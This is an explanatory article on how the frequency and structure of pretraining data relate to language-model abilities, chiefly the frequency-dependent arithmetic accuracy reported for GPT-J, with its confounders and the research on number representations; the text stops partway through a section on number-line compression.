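# How the frequency and structure of pretraining data shape what language models can do

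## What does it mean to trace an ability to the training data?

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable a piece of text is. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of documents, the pretraining corpus, which typically includes web pages, books, scientific articles, computer code and discussion forums. Nobody programs rules for multiplication or grammar into the model, yet it can solve many arithmetic problems and usually makes verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers who trace an ability to the training data try to find out which features of the corpus produce it, such as how often a number occurs or whether the corpus contains worked solutions.

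Tracing an ability to the training data can help show what a language model does when it answers correctly. A model that replies "414" when asked for 23 times 18 may have carried out the multiplication or reproduced an answer from its training data. The reply looks the same either way, so telling which happened requires other evidence.

### Tokens, prediction and prompts

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. *The Pile*, by Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), describes an English corpus of 825 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a billion bytes). Using the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they counted about 0.29 tokens per byte. That is roughly three and a half characters per token, and 260 billion tokens for one copy of the corpus.

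Most current models learn by next-token prediction. Given the words "The capital city of France is", the model computes each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make the token that does follow in the document a little more probable. This lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The penalty is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Each occurrence of a word brings another adjustment, which is the simplest reason to expect frequency to matter.

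BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, learns by masked-word prediction. Training hides some of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. If "are" is hidden in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the model has to give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the singular noun "cabinet" is right before the gap. BERT is convenient for tests of grammar because researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to the two verb forms.

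A trained model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and the worked examples are called "shots". In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested models on arithmetic with simple question-and-answer prompts. A two-shot prompt in this format reads: "Q: What is 12 times 7? A: 84. Q: What is 30 times 5? A: 150. Q: What is 23 times 18? A:". The correct continuation is "414".

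OpenAI's GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers with 76.9% accuracy with no examples in the prompt. Razeghi and colleagues were not convinced that this showed reasoning, since a model trained on so much text might be repeating sums it had seen. They proposed testing whether a model's accuracy depends on how often the numbers in a question appear in its training data. If the model has learned to multiply, its accuracy should not fall much for less frequent numbers.

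### Frequency and structure

Frequency is how often each word occurs in a corpus, and structure is how the words are arranged. Shuffling all the words into random order would preserve their frequencies but destroy the structure, leaving no sentences, proofs or recipes. Some structure lies within a document, as when a worked solution goes through its steps in order or one phrase follows the same template as an earlier one. Structure also lies across documents, as when many pages state one fact in different words.

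Co-occurrence frequency falls in between, because it measures how often terms appear near each other but not how they are used. Razeghi and colleagues counted numbers as co-occurring if they appeared within a five-word window. A multiplication table and a list of bus routes could both add to the count for 23 and 18.

Word frequencies in natural text roughly follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. This can be written as f(r) ≈ C/r, where r is the rank and C is the frequency of the most common word. The tenth most common word therefore occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one, and there is a long tail of rare words.

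Some countries are mentioned far more often than others in training data. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted the mentions of 215 countries and territories in the public training corpus of the language model OLMo 2 for *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, a study of how models learn to compare entities such as countries. China appears about 441 million times, France 211.5 million, Brazil 67.3 million and Luxembourg 6.8 million, so China is mentioned about 65 times as often as Luxembourg.

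"Rare" is therefore relative, since 6.8 million occurrences of the word "Luxembourg" are more than most people will ever read. The counts also depend on what researchers choose to count. Chan and colleagues combined variants of a name, such as "U.S.A." and "United States", and kept running totals so that they could relate a partly trained model to the text it had processed by then rather than to the whole corpus.

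### Counting, retraining and estimating influence

The method that takes the fewest computing resources is to count terms in the training data and correlate the counts with accuracy. Razeghi and colleagues counted how often each whole number with fewer than seven digits appears in the Pile, then tested models trained on the Pile with arithmetic questions. They computed a performance gap, defined as accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms minus accuracy on the least frequent tenth. Counting takes a lot of storage and processing, but it doesn't require training any models. It can show that accuracy rises with frequency, but not that frequency is the cause.

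The difficulty of the arithmetic could instead explain why models are more accurate on problems with frequent numbers. Small numbers are common in text, in dates, prices, lists and page references, and they are also easier to multiply. Working out 3 × 4 takes one step, while 87 × 46 takes four single-digit products and some carrying. A model with a fully general but slightly unreliable method would make more mistakes on larger numbers, so its accuracy would rise with frequency even if frequency had no effect. Number size would then be a confounder, a third factor related to both frequency and accuracy. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and they accept that they may not have eliminated every confounder.

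A training intervention avoids this problem by changing the corpus in one chosen respect, training a model on the result and comparing it with a model trained on the original. If nothing else differs, the change in the corpus caused the change in behaviour. The drawback is the computing time required. *Introducing Olmicro*, the November 2026 announcement of a suite of small research models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives some current figures. Pretraining the smallest model, with 275 million weights, takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, the processors used for training. The largest has 2.7 billion weights and takes about a week on sixteen such machines, or more than a hundred times as much computing. An intervention needs at least two training runs, and more to average out chance differences between them.

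Researchers therefore tend to intervene on small models. Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million weights from scratch. They saw the same patterns in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, but concede that they have no causal evidence at that scale. As Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) observe in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, controlled studies also tend to vary one aspect of training at a time. This is rigorous but slow.

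The remaining method starts from a particular output and works back to single documents. An influence score estimates how the probability of that output would change if one document had carried slightly more weight in training. The method doesn't require retraining the model, and it can find documents that no one would have thought to search for. However, the scores are approximate, and computing them for a full corpus takes a lot of computation. A team at Georgia Tech used the method in 2026 to investigate where a model's social reasoning came from. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, the corpus held about 1.26 billion documents and the researchers scored a sample of 5.68 million, less than half of one per cent. They then checked the scores by making the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents. Its score on a test of social reasoning fell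 further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category.

Influence estimates are worth checking. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which they sometimes did no better than a keyword search at finding relevant documents, and other work in which documents scored highly without containing the relevant information. Those high scores could be errors, or the model could have learned something other than the answer from those documents, perhaps a method.

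### Why the work depends on open data

Tracing an ability to the training data requires access to the corpus. The Pile, published by the research group EleutherAI, was an early public corpus. It combines 22 sources, including filtered web pages (18% of the total by weight), biomedical articles (14%), books (12%), research papers from a preprint server (9%) and computer code (8%). One small component consists entirely of mathematical problems, which Gao and colleagues included because language models were poor at mathematics. They also note that one pass through the Pile repeats some sources and goes through Wikipedia three times, so the number of times a term appears in the files is not quite the number of times it appears in training.

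Razeghi and colleagues chose GPT-Neo and GPT-J over the better-known GPT-3 because EleutherAI had trained both models on the Pile, its own public dataset, while OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data.

Ai2's OLMo project went further. Its first corpus, documented in *Dolma* (2024), had three trillion tokens. Ai2 released the model with more than 500 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular points during training. *OLMo* (2024) lists tools for looking up which data the model trained on at each step, so an outsider could now relate a change in the model's behaviour to the text it had just trained on. OLMo 2, the source of the country counts, followed with models of 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. It came with thousands of checkpoints, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). A few other models are also fully open. *Olmo 3*, Ai2's release announcement of November 2025,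 names Stanford's Marin and the Swiss Apertus.

Models with published training data are exceptions, even among models that people call open. "Open" usually means that anyone can download the weights, which doesn't let researchers count how often something appears in the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Companies that keep their weights private seldom publish the data either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. Training data was among the topics the companies were most opaque about, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it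 reported results on.

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) explains that California and the European Union require developers to publish summaries of what their training datasets contain. These summaries are not detailed enough to work out how often two particular numbers, such as 23 and 414, appear near each other in the data.

When a model's training corpus is not public, researchers can estimate part of its makeup from the text the model generates. Liu and colleagues catalogued 92 downloadable models, few of which had a public corpus. They had each model generate thousands of texts from an empty prompt and sorted the results by type. Where they could check, the share of web-like text closely tracked the real share of web pages in the corpus (a correlation of 0.92). Finer stylistic features matched less well, and the method cannot recover counts of single words.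 For the commercial models that most people use, researchers outside the companies can therefore measure accuracy but not the training-data frequencies to compare it with, and they cannot rerun the training.

### Rewriting documents and retraining

With open data and checkpoints, researchers can intervene on the training data without training a whole model from scratch. Nadkarni and colleagues describe how. The researcher selects test questions on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, then finds documents in one stretch of the training data that seem relevant to them. The researcher alters or replaces those documents and repeats the training from the checkpoint before that stretch, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the remaining documents.

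Researchers tested whether co-occurrence causes models to learn simple facts, such as the capital of France, using OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights. For facts that a model had just learned, they replaced every document in the preceding stretch of training that mentioned both terms ("France" and "Paris"). This affected between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. The learning disappeared altogether only when they replaced every document that mentioned either term, up to 44% of the total. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case. Co-occurrence therefore helps a model learn a fact, but it is not the only cause. Earlier stretches of training may also have contributed, or chains of statements that link the two terms across several documents.

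The matching in this recipe is imprecise, since a page can mention Paris and France without mentioning capitals. GPT-5 judged samples of the matched documents for this and other sets of questions, and the share with enough information to give the answer ranged from 10% to 61%, depending on the questions and the search method. The results are also noisy. Two runs from the same checkpoint over the same data in the same order gave different results, which was attributed to the way training is spread over many GPUs, and results were averaged over three to five runs for each condition. To limit cost, only short stretches of 150 or 500 steps were retrained, all within the first 6,000 steps of training, and effects at that stage may not last into the finished model.

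Editing text also has side effects, unless the edits are small. To reduce gender bias, for example, Nadkarni and colleagues swapped only the pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions, and the bias shrank. But small edits may be too weak to affect other behaviours, and replacing whole documents changes the subject matter and the frequency of many unrelated words. When Chan and colleagues evened out how often each country appeared in a corpus, they had to replace passages about United States politics with passages about, say, tropical fruit in Madagascar, which changed the corpus's topics as well as its country counts. They know of no straightforward way to avoid this.

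## Do models calculate better with numbers they have seen more often?

Razeghi and colleagues compared their counts with the models' answers and found that GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, multiplies far more accurately when the numbers in a question are common in the Pile. They also tested two smaller models, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B, which have 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights.

For example, GPT-J's accuracy on questions that begin "What is 24 times" was more than 20 percentage points higher than on questions that begin "What is 23 times". The two numbers are almost the same size, but 24 appears more often in the Pile. One pair doesn't prove much, since 24 is also even and has more divisors than 23, so the study compared accuracy with frequency across all the numbers below 100.

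### Counting numbers and writing questions

To count the numbers, the researchers split the text at its spaces. They write ω{23} for the frequency of 23, and ω{23, 18} for how often 23 and 18 occur together within the five-word window. A third count, ω{23, 414}, is for the first number in the question and the correct answer to 23 × 18. Order doesn't matter, so "18" before "23" also counts toward ω{23, 18}.

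Counting how often a number appears near the answer in the pretraining data comes closest to testing for recall. If a model had memorized that 23 times 18 is 414, it would probably have seen 23 and 414 near each other. But many passages that contain both numbers will have nothing to do with multiplication. *Snoopy* (Razeghi, Mekala and colleagues, 2022) presents an online tool that lets researchers plot accuracy against such counts without processing the corpus themselves.

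Two of the eleven tasks were addition and multiplication. In both, the first operand (the first number in the question) was below 100 and the second ran from 1 to 50, which gave 5,000 questions per task. Two further tasks used the same questions but replaced "plus" or "times" with "#", so the model had to work out the operation from the examples in the prompt. For example, if 12 # 7 is 84 and 30 # 5 is 150, then "#" must mean multiplication.

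The other seven tasks were conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes or decades to years. For these, Razeghi and colleagues chose the numbers that appear most often near the unit's name in the Pile. They expected conversions to be easier than two-digit multiplication, because every question in a task multiplies by the same number, such as 60 for hours to minutes. The minutes-to-seconds task had 79 questions and the other six had 100 each.

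GPT-J answered each set of questions with 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 shots. The choice of examples can affect a model's answers, so the researchers averaged the results over five random selections. In multiplication, the accuracy for a first operand such as 24 is therefore based on about 250 answers, from 50 second operands with five selections of examples each.

### How the performance gap works

The performance gap depends only on the most and least frequent tenths of the terms. Suppose a test has 20 first operands, ranked by how often they appear in the corpus. The top and bottom tenths contain two numbers each. If the model scores 80% and 70% on the two most frequent numbers, the average is 75%. If it scores 10% and 0% on the two least frequent, the average is 5%. The performance gap is then 75 − 5 = 70 percentage points, whatever the model scores on the other sixteen numbers.

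The real multiplication task had about a hundred first operands, so the gap compares roughly ten numbers with ten others. The researchers also computed the gap from the paired counts. A first operand and an answer determine the whole question (if 23 times something is 414, the something is 18), so this version ranks individual questions, with about 500 in each tenth.

### What GPT-J got right

The table gives GPT-J's accuracy and performance gap on all eleven tasks, as Razeghi and colleagues first reported them. The gap is based on the frequency of the first operand for the four arithmetic tasks, and on how often the number appears near the unit for the conversions.

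| Task | Accuracy, 2 shots (%) | Gap, 2 shots (points) | Accuracy, 16 shots (%) | Gap, 16 shots (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Multiplication with "#" | 3.1 | 14.1 | 11.0 | 39.6 |
| Addition with "#" | 7.8 | 18.1 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
| Minutes to seconds | 25.5 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 82.7 |
| Hours to minutes | 19.4 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 80.1 |
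| Days to hours | 12.1 | 28.9 | 43.3 | 62.8 |
| Weeks to days | 13.1 | 43.5 | 28.0 | 22.1 |
| Months to weeks | 30.1 | 8.5 | 84.5 | 43.4 |
| Years to months | 21.8 | 58.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 76.5 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-J averaged 35.9% on two-shot multiplication, but its accuracy was 77.6 points higher for the most frequent operands than for the least frequent. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so GPT-J must have got at least 77.6% of the questions right for the most frequent operands and at most 22.4% for the least frequent.

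The gap was even wider, at 89.9 points, when the researchers ranked questions by how often the first operand appears near the answer. It was 79.3 points when they ranked them by how often the two operands appear near each other. The difference suggests that models do better when they have seen the answer near one of the operands, as they would if they recall some products. But easy questions also tend to have small answers, which are common in text for many other reasons.

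GPT-J was much better at addition, with a gap of 16.8 points. When the prompt showed "#" in place of the operation, its two-shot accuracy on the same additions fell from 88.2% to 7.8%. It could evidently add most of these numbers, so the main difficulty must have been working out what "#" meant from two examples. It still got more questions right when the operands were frequent. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model may have been matching patterns from its training data instead of inferring the operation.

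More examples in the prompt often widened the gap. For minutes-to-seconds conversions, accuracy more than doubled between 2 and 16 shots, while the gap grew from 62.5 to 82.7 points. The researchers conclude that accuracy improved mainly on the more frequent questions. But the gap for ordinary multiplication shrank slightly, and for weeks-to-days conversions it rose to 70.6 points at 8 shots before falling to 22.1 at 16. A tenth of the weeks-to-days task is only ten questions, so a few different answers can change the gap substantially.

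Converting decades to years is the clear exception. GPT-J scored 96.7% on it with four shots and 99.6% with eight, when the gap was zero. The model only has to put a "0" at the end of the number, and Razeghi and colleagues think it may have generalised that simple rule. They also acknowledge that counting a different frequency might reveal an effect.

The decades result is also evidence against the explanation that the other gaps arose because GPT-J had too little text about the less frequent terms. On the researchers' plots, each number appears near "decade" roughly a thousand to a hundred thousand times, and near "year" roughly a hundred thousand to a million times. GPT-J had seen far less text about decades, yet with enough examples it converted rare and common numbers of decades equally well. It did not do so when converting years to months, which requires multiplying by 12.

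### Floor and ceiling effects

It is hard to interpret a performance gap without knowing the model's accuracy. A model that gets almost everything wrong has too few correct answers to produce a large gap (a floor effect), and one that gets almost everything right has too few errors (a ceiling effect).

Overall accuracy limits how large the gap can be. The most frequent tenth of operands accounts for a tenth of the questions, so its accuracy can be at most ten times the overall accuracy. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J scored 1.6% on addition, so the gap could be at most 16 points. It was 8.4 points, about half the maximum. The same limit applies to errors, so when overall accuracy is 99.6% and the error rate is 0.4%, the gap can be at most 4 points.

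The gap grows with more shots partly because accuracy starts near the floor. On multiplication with "#", GPT-J's accuracy rose from 3.1% at 2 shots to 11.0% at 16, while the gap rose from 14.1 to 39.6 points. Dividing each gap by ten times the accuracy gives the difference between the shares of correct answers that came from the most and least frequent tenths of operands. That difference fell from 45 percentage points at 2 shots to 36 at 16, so correct answers became less concentrated on frequent numbers even though the gap nearly tripled.

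The ceiling makes addition look less sensitive to frequency than it may be. Suppose accuracy fell in a straight line from 100% for the most frequent number. To average 88.2%, it would have to fall to 76.4% for the least frequent, and the gap would be about 21 points. The measured gap of 16.8 points is not far below that. So the gap is smaller for addition than for multiplication, where it is 77.6 points, partly because there were fewer addition errors to distribute across the numbers.

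Accuracy on converting decades to years was close to the ceiling at 8 shots, but not at 4. An accuracy of 96.7% allowed for a gap of up to 33 points between common and rare numbers, but the measured gap was 2.9. The few errors were therefore not concentrated on rare numbers, which makes this result better evidence of a general rule than the perfect score at 16 shots.

Number frequency makes less difference to the accuracy of small models. Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B were less accurate than GPT-J, did well only on questions with frequent numbers, and were less affected by frequency overall. *Pythia* (2023), which describes a later set of EleutherAI models, repeats the multiplication test on models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same order. At the end of training, the four-shot accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers was 8.6 points for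 the model with 160 million weights, 12.8 for 1 billion, 66.0 for 2.8 billion and 75.6 for 12 billion. The smallest models had small gaps because they rarely got an answer right, whatever the numbers.

Newer models make few mistakes on arithmetic with small numbers. Those in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) score between 97.7% and 99.6% with two-digit numbers, and lower with four and six digits. A test that stops at 99 would therefore leave little room for a gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers.

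### The published version and the test for memorised answers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) first released *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* in February and published a revised version in December. For the published version, they let both operands run from 0 to 99, which doubled the number of arithmetic questions to 10,000 per task. They also counted the numbers again with a tokenizer designed for English text.

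The main finding still held. Two-shot multiplication accuracy was lower, at 25.5%, with a gap of 69.2 points when measured by a single operand and 87.0 points when measured by operand and answer together. Addition accuracy fell to 80.6% and its gap grew to 29.2 points, as expected when there are more errors to distribute.

Other results were less stable. In the new figures, the addition gap shrank from 29.2 to 17.9 points between 2 and 16 shots, and the gap for addition with "#" peaked at 4 shots and then fell. The claim that gaps grow with more examples therefore holds for most of the conversions and for multiplication with "#", but not for ordinary arithmetic. The conversion accuracies are identical in the two versions, so the changes in those gaps, some as large as 10.6 points, presumably come from the recount alone.

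The published version also tests whether GPT-J had simply memorised whole calculations. Accuracy was higher on questions whose three numbers (such as 23, 18 and 414) often appear together in the Pile. The researchers treated questions that GPT-J answered correctly more than 85% of the time as probably memorised, and removed them. Accuracy on the remaining questions still depended strongly on how frequent the operands were, so the researchers conclude that memorised calculations cannot explain the whole effect.

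The test is indirect, because a high score doesn't distinguish a product the model has memorised from one it can reliably calculate. GPT-J would presumably get 2 × 10 right every time in either case. Removing such questions probably removes most of the memorised answers, but it also removes the calculations the model does most reliably.

OpenAI had argued on different grounds that GPT-3 was not reciting sums. It checked how much the test questions overlapped with the training data in thirteen-word sequences, and noted that phrases of the form "23 plus 18" were uncommon there. Razeghi and colleagues argue that these checks are too narrow, because GPT-J's accuracy varied with how often a single number appeared anywhere in the corpus, which a search for whole phrases would miss.

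### Should a model that can multiply show no gap?

Razeghi and colleagues expect a model that has learned to multiply to show little or no gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers. They suggest that the lack of a gap may be necessary for reasoning, though not sufficient, and the models they tested did show a gap. They acknowledge that "reasoning" has no settled definition.

People also multiply some numbers more easily than others. According to *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries*, they take longer and make more mistakes on products such as 9 × 8 than on 2 × 3. One explanation is that pupils practise the larger products less. Another is that larger problems call up competing answers, so that 8 × 6 brings to mind 56 as well as 48. Psychologists still disagree about the cause.

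In *Perceiving fingers in single-digit arithmetic problems*, Berteletti and Booth (2015) asked 39 children aged 8 to 13 to judge whether proposed answers to multiplication problems were right. The children accepted correct answers 96.7% of the time when both factors were 5 or less and 79% of the time when both were above 5. This gap of almost 18 points is close to GPT-J's for addition, and few teachers would conclude from it that the children couldn't multiply.

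But the comparison also supports Razeghi and colleagues in one respect. Schools teach multiplication tables by rote, and Berteletti and Booth cite evidence that children and adults mostly retrieve products from memory. Subtraction, which schools teach as a procedure, showed a smaller difference in the same children, 93.7% for small problems against 88.3% for large ones. The study defined "large" differently for the two operations, so the differences are only roughly comparable. Still, the smaller difference for subtraction fits the idea that the particular numbers matter more when people answer from memory than when they use a procedure.

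Practice may matter for procedures too. Pupils are more accurate on the types of fraction and decimal problems that appear more often in their textbooks, and *Biased problem distributions in assignments parallel those in textbooks* (Tian, Leib and colleagues) reports that classroom assignments are unbalanced in similar ways. Familiarity also affects logical reasoning. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), both people and models judged arguments more accurately when the content agreed with what they knew of the world. The effect was small on the easiest task and large on the hardest, much as the performance gap is small for addition and large for multiplication.

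A gap can therefore exist even in someone who knows how to solve the problem. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what a person does on a particular occasion. An anxious student may fail an exam despite knowing the material. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) points out that researchers readily use this distinction to question a model's successes but seldom to excuse its failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format among the things that can hide an ability, and warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet.

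GPT-J answered 1.6% of addition questions correctly with no examples and 88.2% with two. Two worked sums can't have taught it to add, so it must already have been able to, and the first score mostly reflects a failure to respond in the expected way. This kind of failure doesn't so easily explain the gap between frequent and infrequent numbers, because both appeared in the same format with the same number of examples. Something about the numbers themselves has to account for that gap.

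In the published version, Razeghi and colleagues consider whether GPT-J has a general method for multiplying but doesn't recognise the rarer numbers well enough to apply it. They argue that recognising numbers is part of numerical reasoning, so a model that fails to do so still lacks the skill. They also doubt that recognition is the problem, since even the least frequent numbers in the test appear millions of times in the Pile. Recognition may still be part of the problem, though, because Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found that how precisely a model represents numbers explains a large part of its errors in elementary arithmetic.

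The study also doesn't test rare numbers. All the operands come from the 200 most frequent numbers in the corpus, which the researchers chose because they expected the models to represent them reliably. The test therefore compares very common numbers with extremely common ones, and the gap might be wider if it included rarer numbers such as 7,583.

The absence of a gap is also weak evidence. When converting hours to minutes with no examples, GPT-J had an accuracy of 1.0% and a gap of zero, so it met the proposed condition because almost all its answers were wrong. A model that had memorised all 5,000 products would also have no gap.

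The multiplication results rule out that GPT-J had a method that worked equally well for every number below 100. They don't show whether the model recalled answers, used a general method that often goes wrong, or represented some numbers poorly, and it may have done all three. Razeghi and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims a model can reason should first show that its accuracy holds up across frequencies, and that benchmarks should report the performance gap between frequent and rare terms. Some later researchers have taken up the concern. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) treats frequency as a necessary control in any comparison of a model's numerical answers.

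The researchers measured a correlation, although they often write of the "effect" or "impact" of frequency, and they call for training interventions to find the cause. Besides number size, tokenization could be a confounder, because tokenizers may split longer numbers into more pieces. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) uses a single measure, based on the number of digits in a question, for both the splitting and the expected rarity of large numbers, so it can't separate their effects either.

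## Is rarity itself the cause of the arithmetic errors?

Rare numbers are usually larger and less round than common ones. They also tend to take up more tokens and involve harder carrying. Any of these differences could lower a model's accuracy, even if the model had seen every number equally often.

### What goes with rarity

A number's size is the hardest factor to separate from its frequency. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) counted about six million mentions of the numbers 1 to 1,000 in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Frequency fell roughly as n^−0.77, so a number ten times as large appears about a sixth as often. Larger numbers are also harder to multiply, so a test of rarity alone would compare numbers of nearly the same size but different frequencies.

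Even when two numbers are close in size, one may be rounder than the other. For example, 50 × 6 is just 5 × 6 with a zero on the end, while 47 × 6 needs a carry. Round numbers are also more common in text. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the counts of the numbers 0 to 999 in a web corpus have regular peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Comparing numbers with the same last digit, such as 43 and 53, would remove most of this difference.

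Tokenization matters more for long numbers. GPT-5's tokenizer cuts digits into groups of three from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and other models from 2024 and 2025 to add random numbers of up to 100 digits. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. Rarity can't explain this, because random numbers of 30 or 31 digits have almost certainly never appeared in the training data. But tokenization can't explain much of GPT-J's gap on first operands, since GPT-J's tokenizer keeps numbers below 100 whole. Tokenization might still affect the longer products.

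Carrying is difficult because models write answers from left to right, while carries move from right to left. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 293, the middle digits add up to 13, so 1 carries into the hundreds. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so whether 1 carries depends on the last digits. Those are two digits ahead, so the model has to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

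The researchers tested this on sets of 100 three-digit additions with different kinds of carry. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models, had trouble with the first digit only in the two sets where the middle digits add up to 9. One of those sets involved no carrying, so the difficulty was in predicting whether there would be a carry. The researchers calculate that the one-digit rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to Gemma's 97.1% and somewhat above Mistral's 94.6%. But they assume that all 19 possible sums of two digits are equally likely. If the digits themselves are equally likely, the sum is 9 a tenth of the time and the rule would be right 95% of the time, which is closer to Mistral's score than to Gemma's.

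A clean test would hold all four properties fixed. For example, 911 + 34 and 921 + 34 have operands of the same length, with the same last digits and no carries. 911, the American emergency number, is presumably far more common, but most of its mentions have nothing to do with quantity. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models how similar pairs of numbers were. The ratings depended partly on numerical distance and partly on how many digits would have to change to turn one into the other. A model may therefore learn a lot about "911" as a string of digits and little about it as a quantity. Ideally, the test would count only the mentions that use each number as a quantity.

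### How models represent numbers

If a model represents rare numbers less precisely, it could make more mistakes with them even if its method of calculation is sound. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Kadlčík and colleagues tried to read the value of a number from its embedding in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which have a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999.

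Earlier probes looked for a quantity that rises steadily with the number, and were not very accurate. Kadlčík and colleagues instead built their probe around waves, because parts of the embeddings rise and fall repeatedly as the numbers increase. A wave that repeats every ten numbers gives the last digit, and slower waves give the approximate size. They trained the probe on 95% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every number. It was almost always right in most of the models. When they shuffled the embeddings, its accuracy dropped to zero, so the probe was not producing the pattern by itself.

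Imprecise embeddings explain more of the errors in some models than in others. The probe decoded at least one operand incorrectly in 21% to 41% of the addition errors made by three OLMo 2 models, but in only 1% to 8% of those made by three Llama 3 models. Probe errors and addition errors would sometimes coincide by chance, because a model with many imprecise embeddings will have them in many questions, including ones it gets right.

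Changing the embeddings gives more direct evidence. In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe decoded four numbers incorrectly: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those embeddings to fit the wave pattern, and the error rate on additions involving the four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. On multiplication it fell only from 8.5% to 7.7%. Imprecise embeddings therefore cause some errors, but rarity can't be the only reason for the imprecision, since 0 and 4 are among the most common numbers in text. OLMo 2 32B mostly lacks the wave pattern and still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so the pattern isn't essential for accurate addition.

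Several of the same researchers looked beyond the embeddings in a follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025). They pushed a model's internal activations towards the wave pattern for the correct answer, which corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. The method requires knowing the answer in advance, so it can't be used to improve a model's arithmetic in practice, but it shows that the representation affects the output.

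Fu and colleagues tested whether frequency alone produces a useful representation. They trained one model with 300 million weights on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with every number replaced by a random one. They drew the random numbers in proportion to their original frequencies, so common numbers stayed common but no longer appeared in meaningful contexts. Both models' embeddings had the wave pattern. A probe for reading the last digit scored 85 on the first model and about 0 on the second, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. With further training, the first model also learned to add long numbers much faster than the second.

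This result is hard to reconcile with the view in *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues) that number embeddings mainly reflect frequency. It also suggests another explanation for the correlation between frequency and accuracy. Common numbers usually appear in more informative contexts than rare ones, and those contexts may matter more than frequency itself.

### Why large numbers might be less distinct

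Several studies have found that models represent numbers on a compressed line, where 100 and 200 are about as far apart as 10 and 20. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) derives this from frequency. Let φ(n) be the position of the number n on a line of length 1, and p(n) its frequency. If noise blurs every position equally, a model can tell n from its neighbours more easily where the spacing φ′(n) is wider. Suppose training rewards telling numbers apart in proportion to how often they occur. The best line then maximises

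∫ p(n) log φ′(n) dn, subject to ∫ φ′(n) dn = 1.

The solution is φ′(n) ∝ p(n), which gives each number an amount of space proportional to its frequency. If p(n) is proportional to 1/n, then φ(n) is proportional to log n, which is the compressed number line. The derivation describes an idealised model, but it suggests that large numbers may be indistinct because they are rare. In that case, size would be more than a confounder, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect of frequency.

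Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four real corpora and fitted count(N) ∝ N^α to each. A more negative α means large numbers are rarer. For nine models trained on those corpora, they projected the internal representations of numbers onto a single line and estimated a factor β, which is smaller when the line is more compressed.

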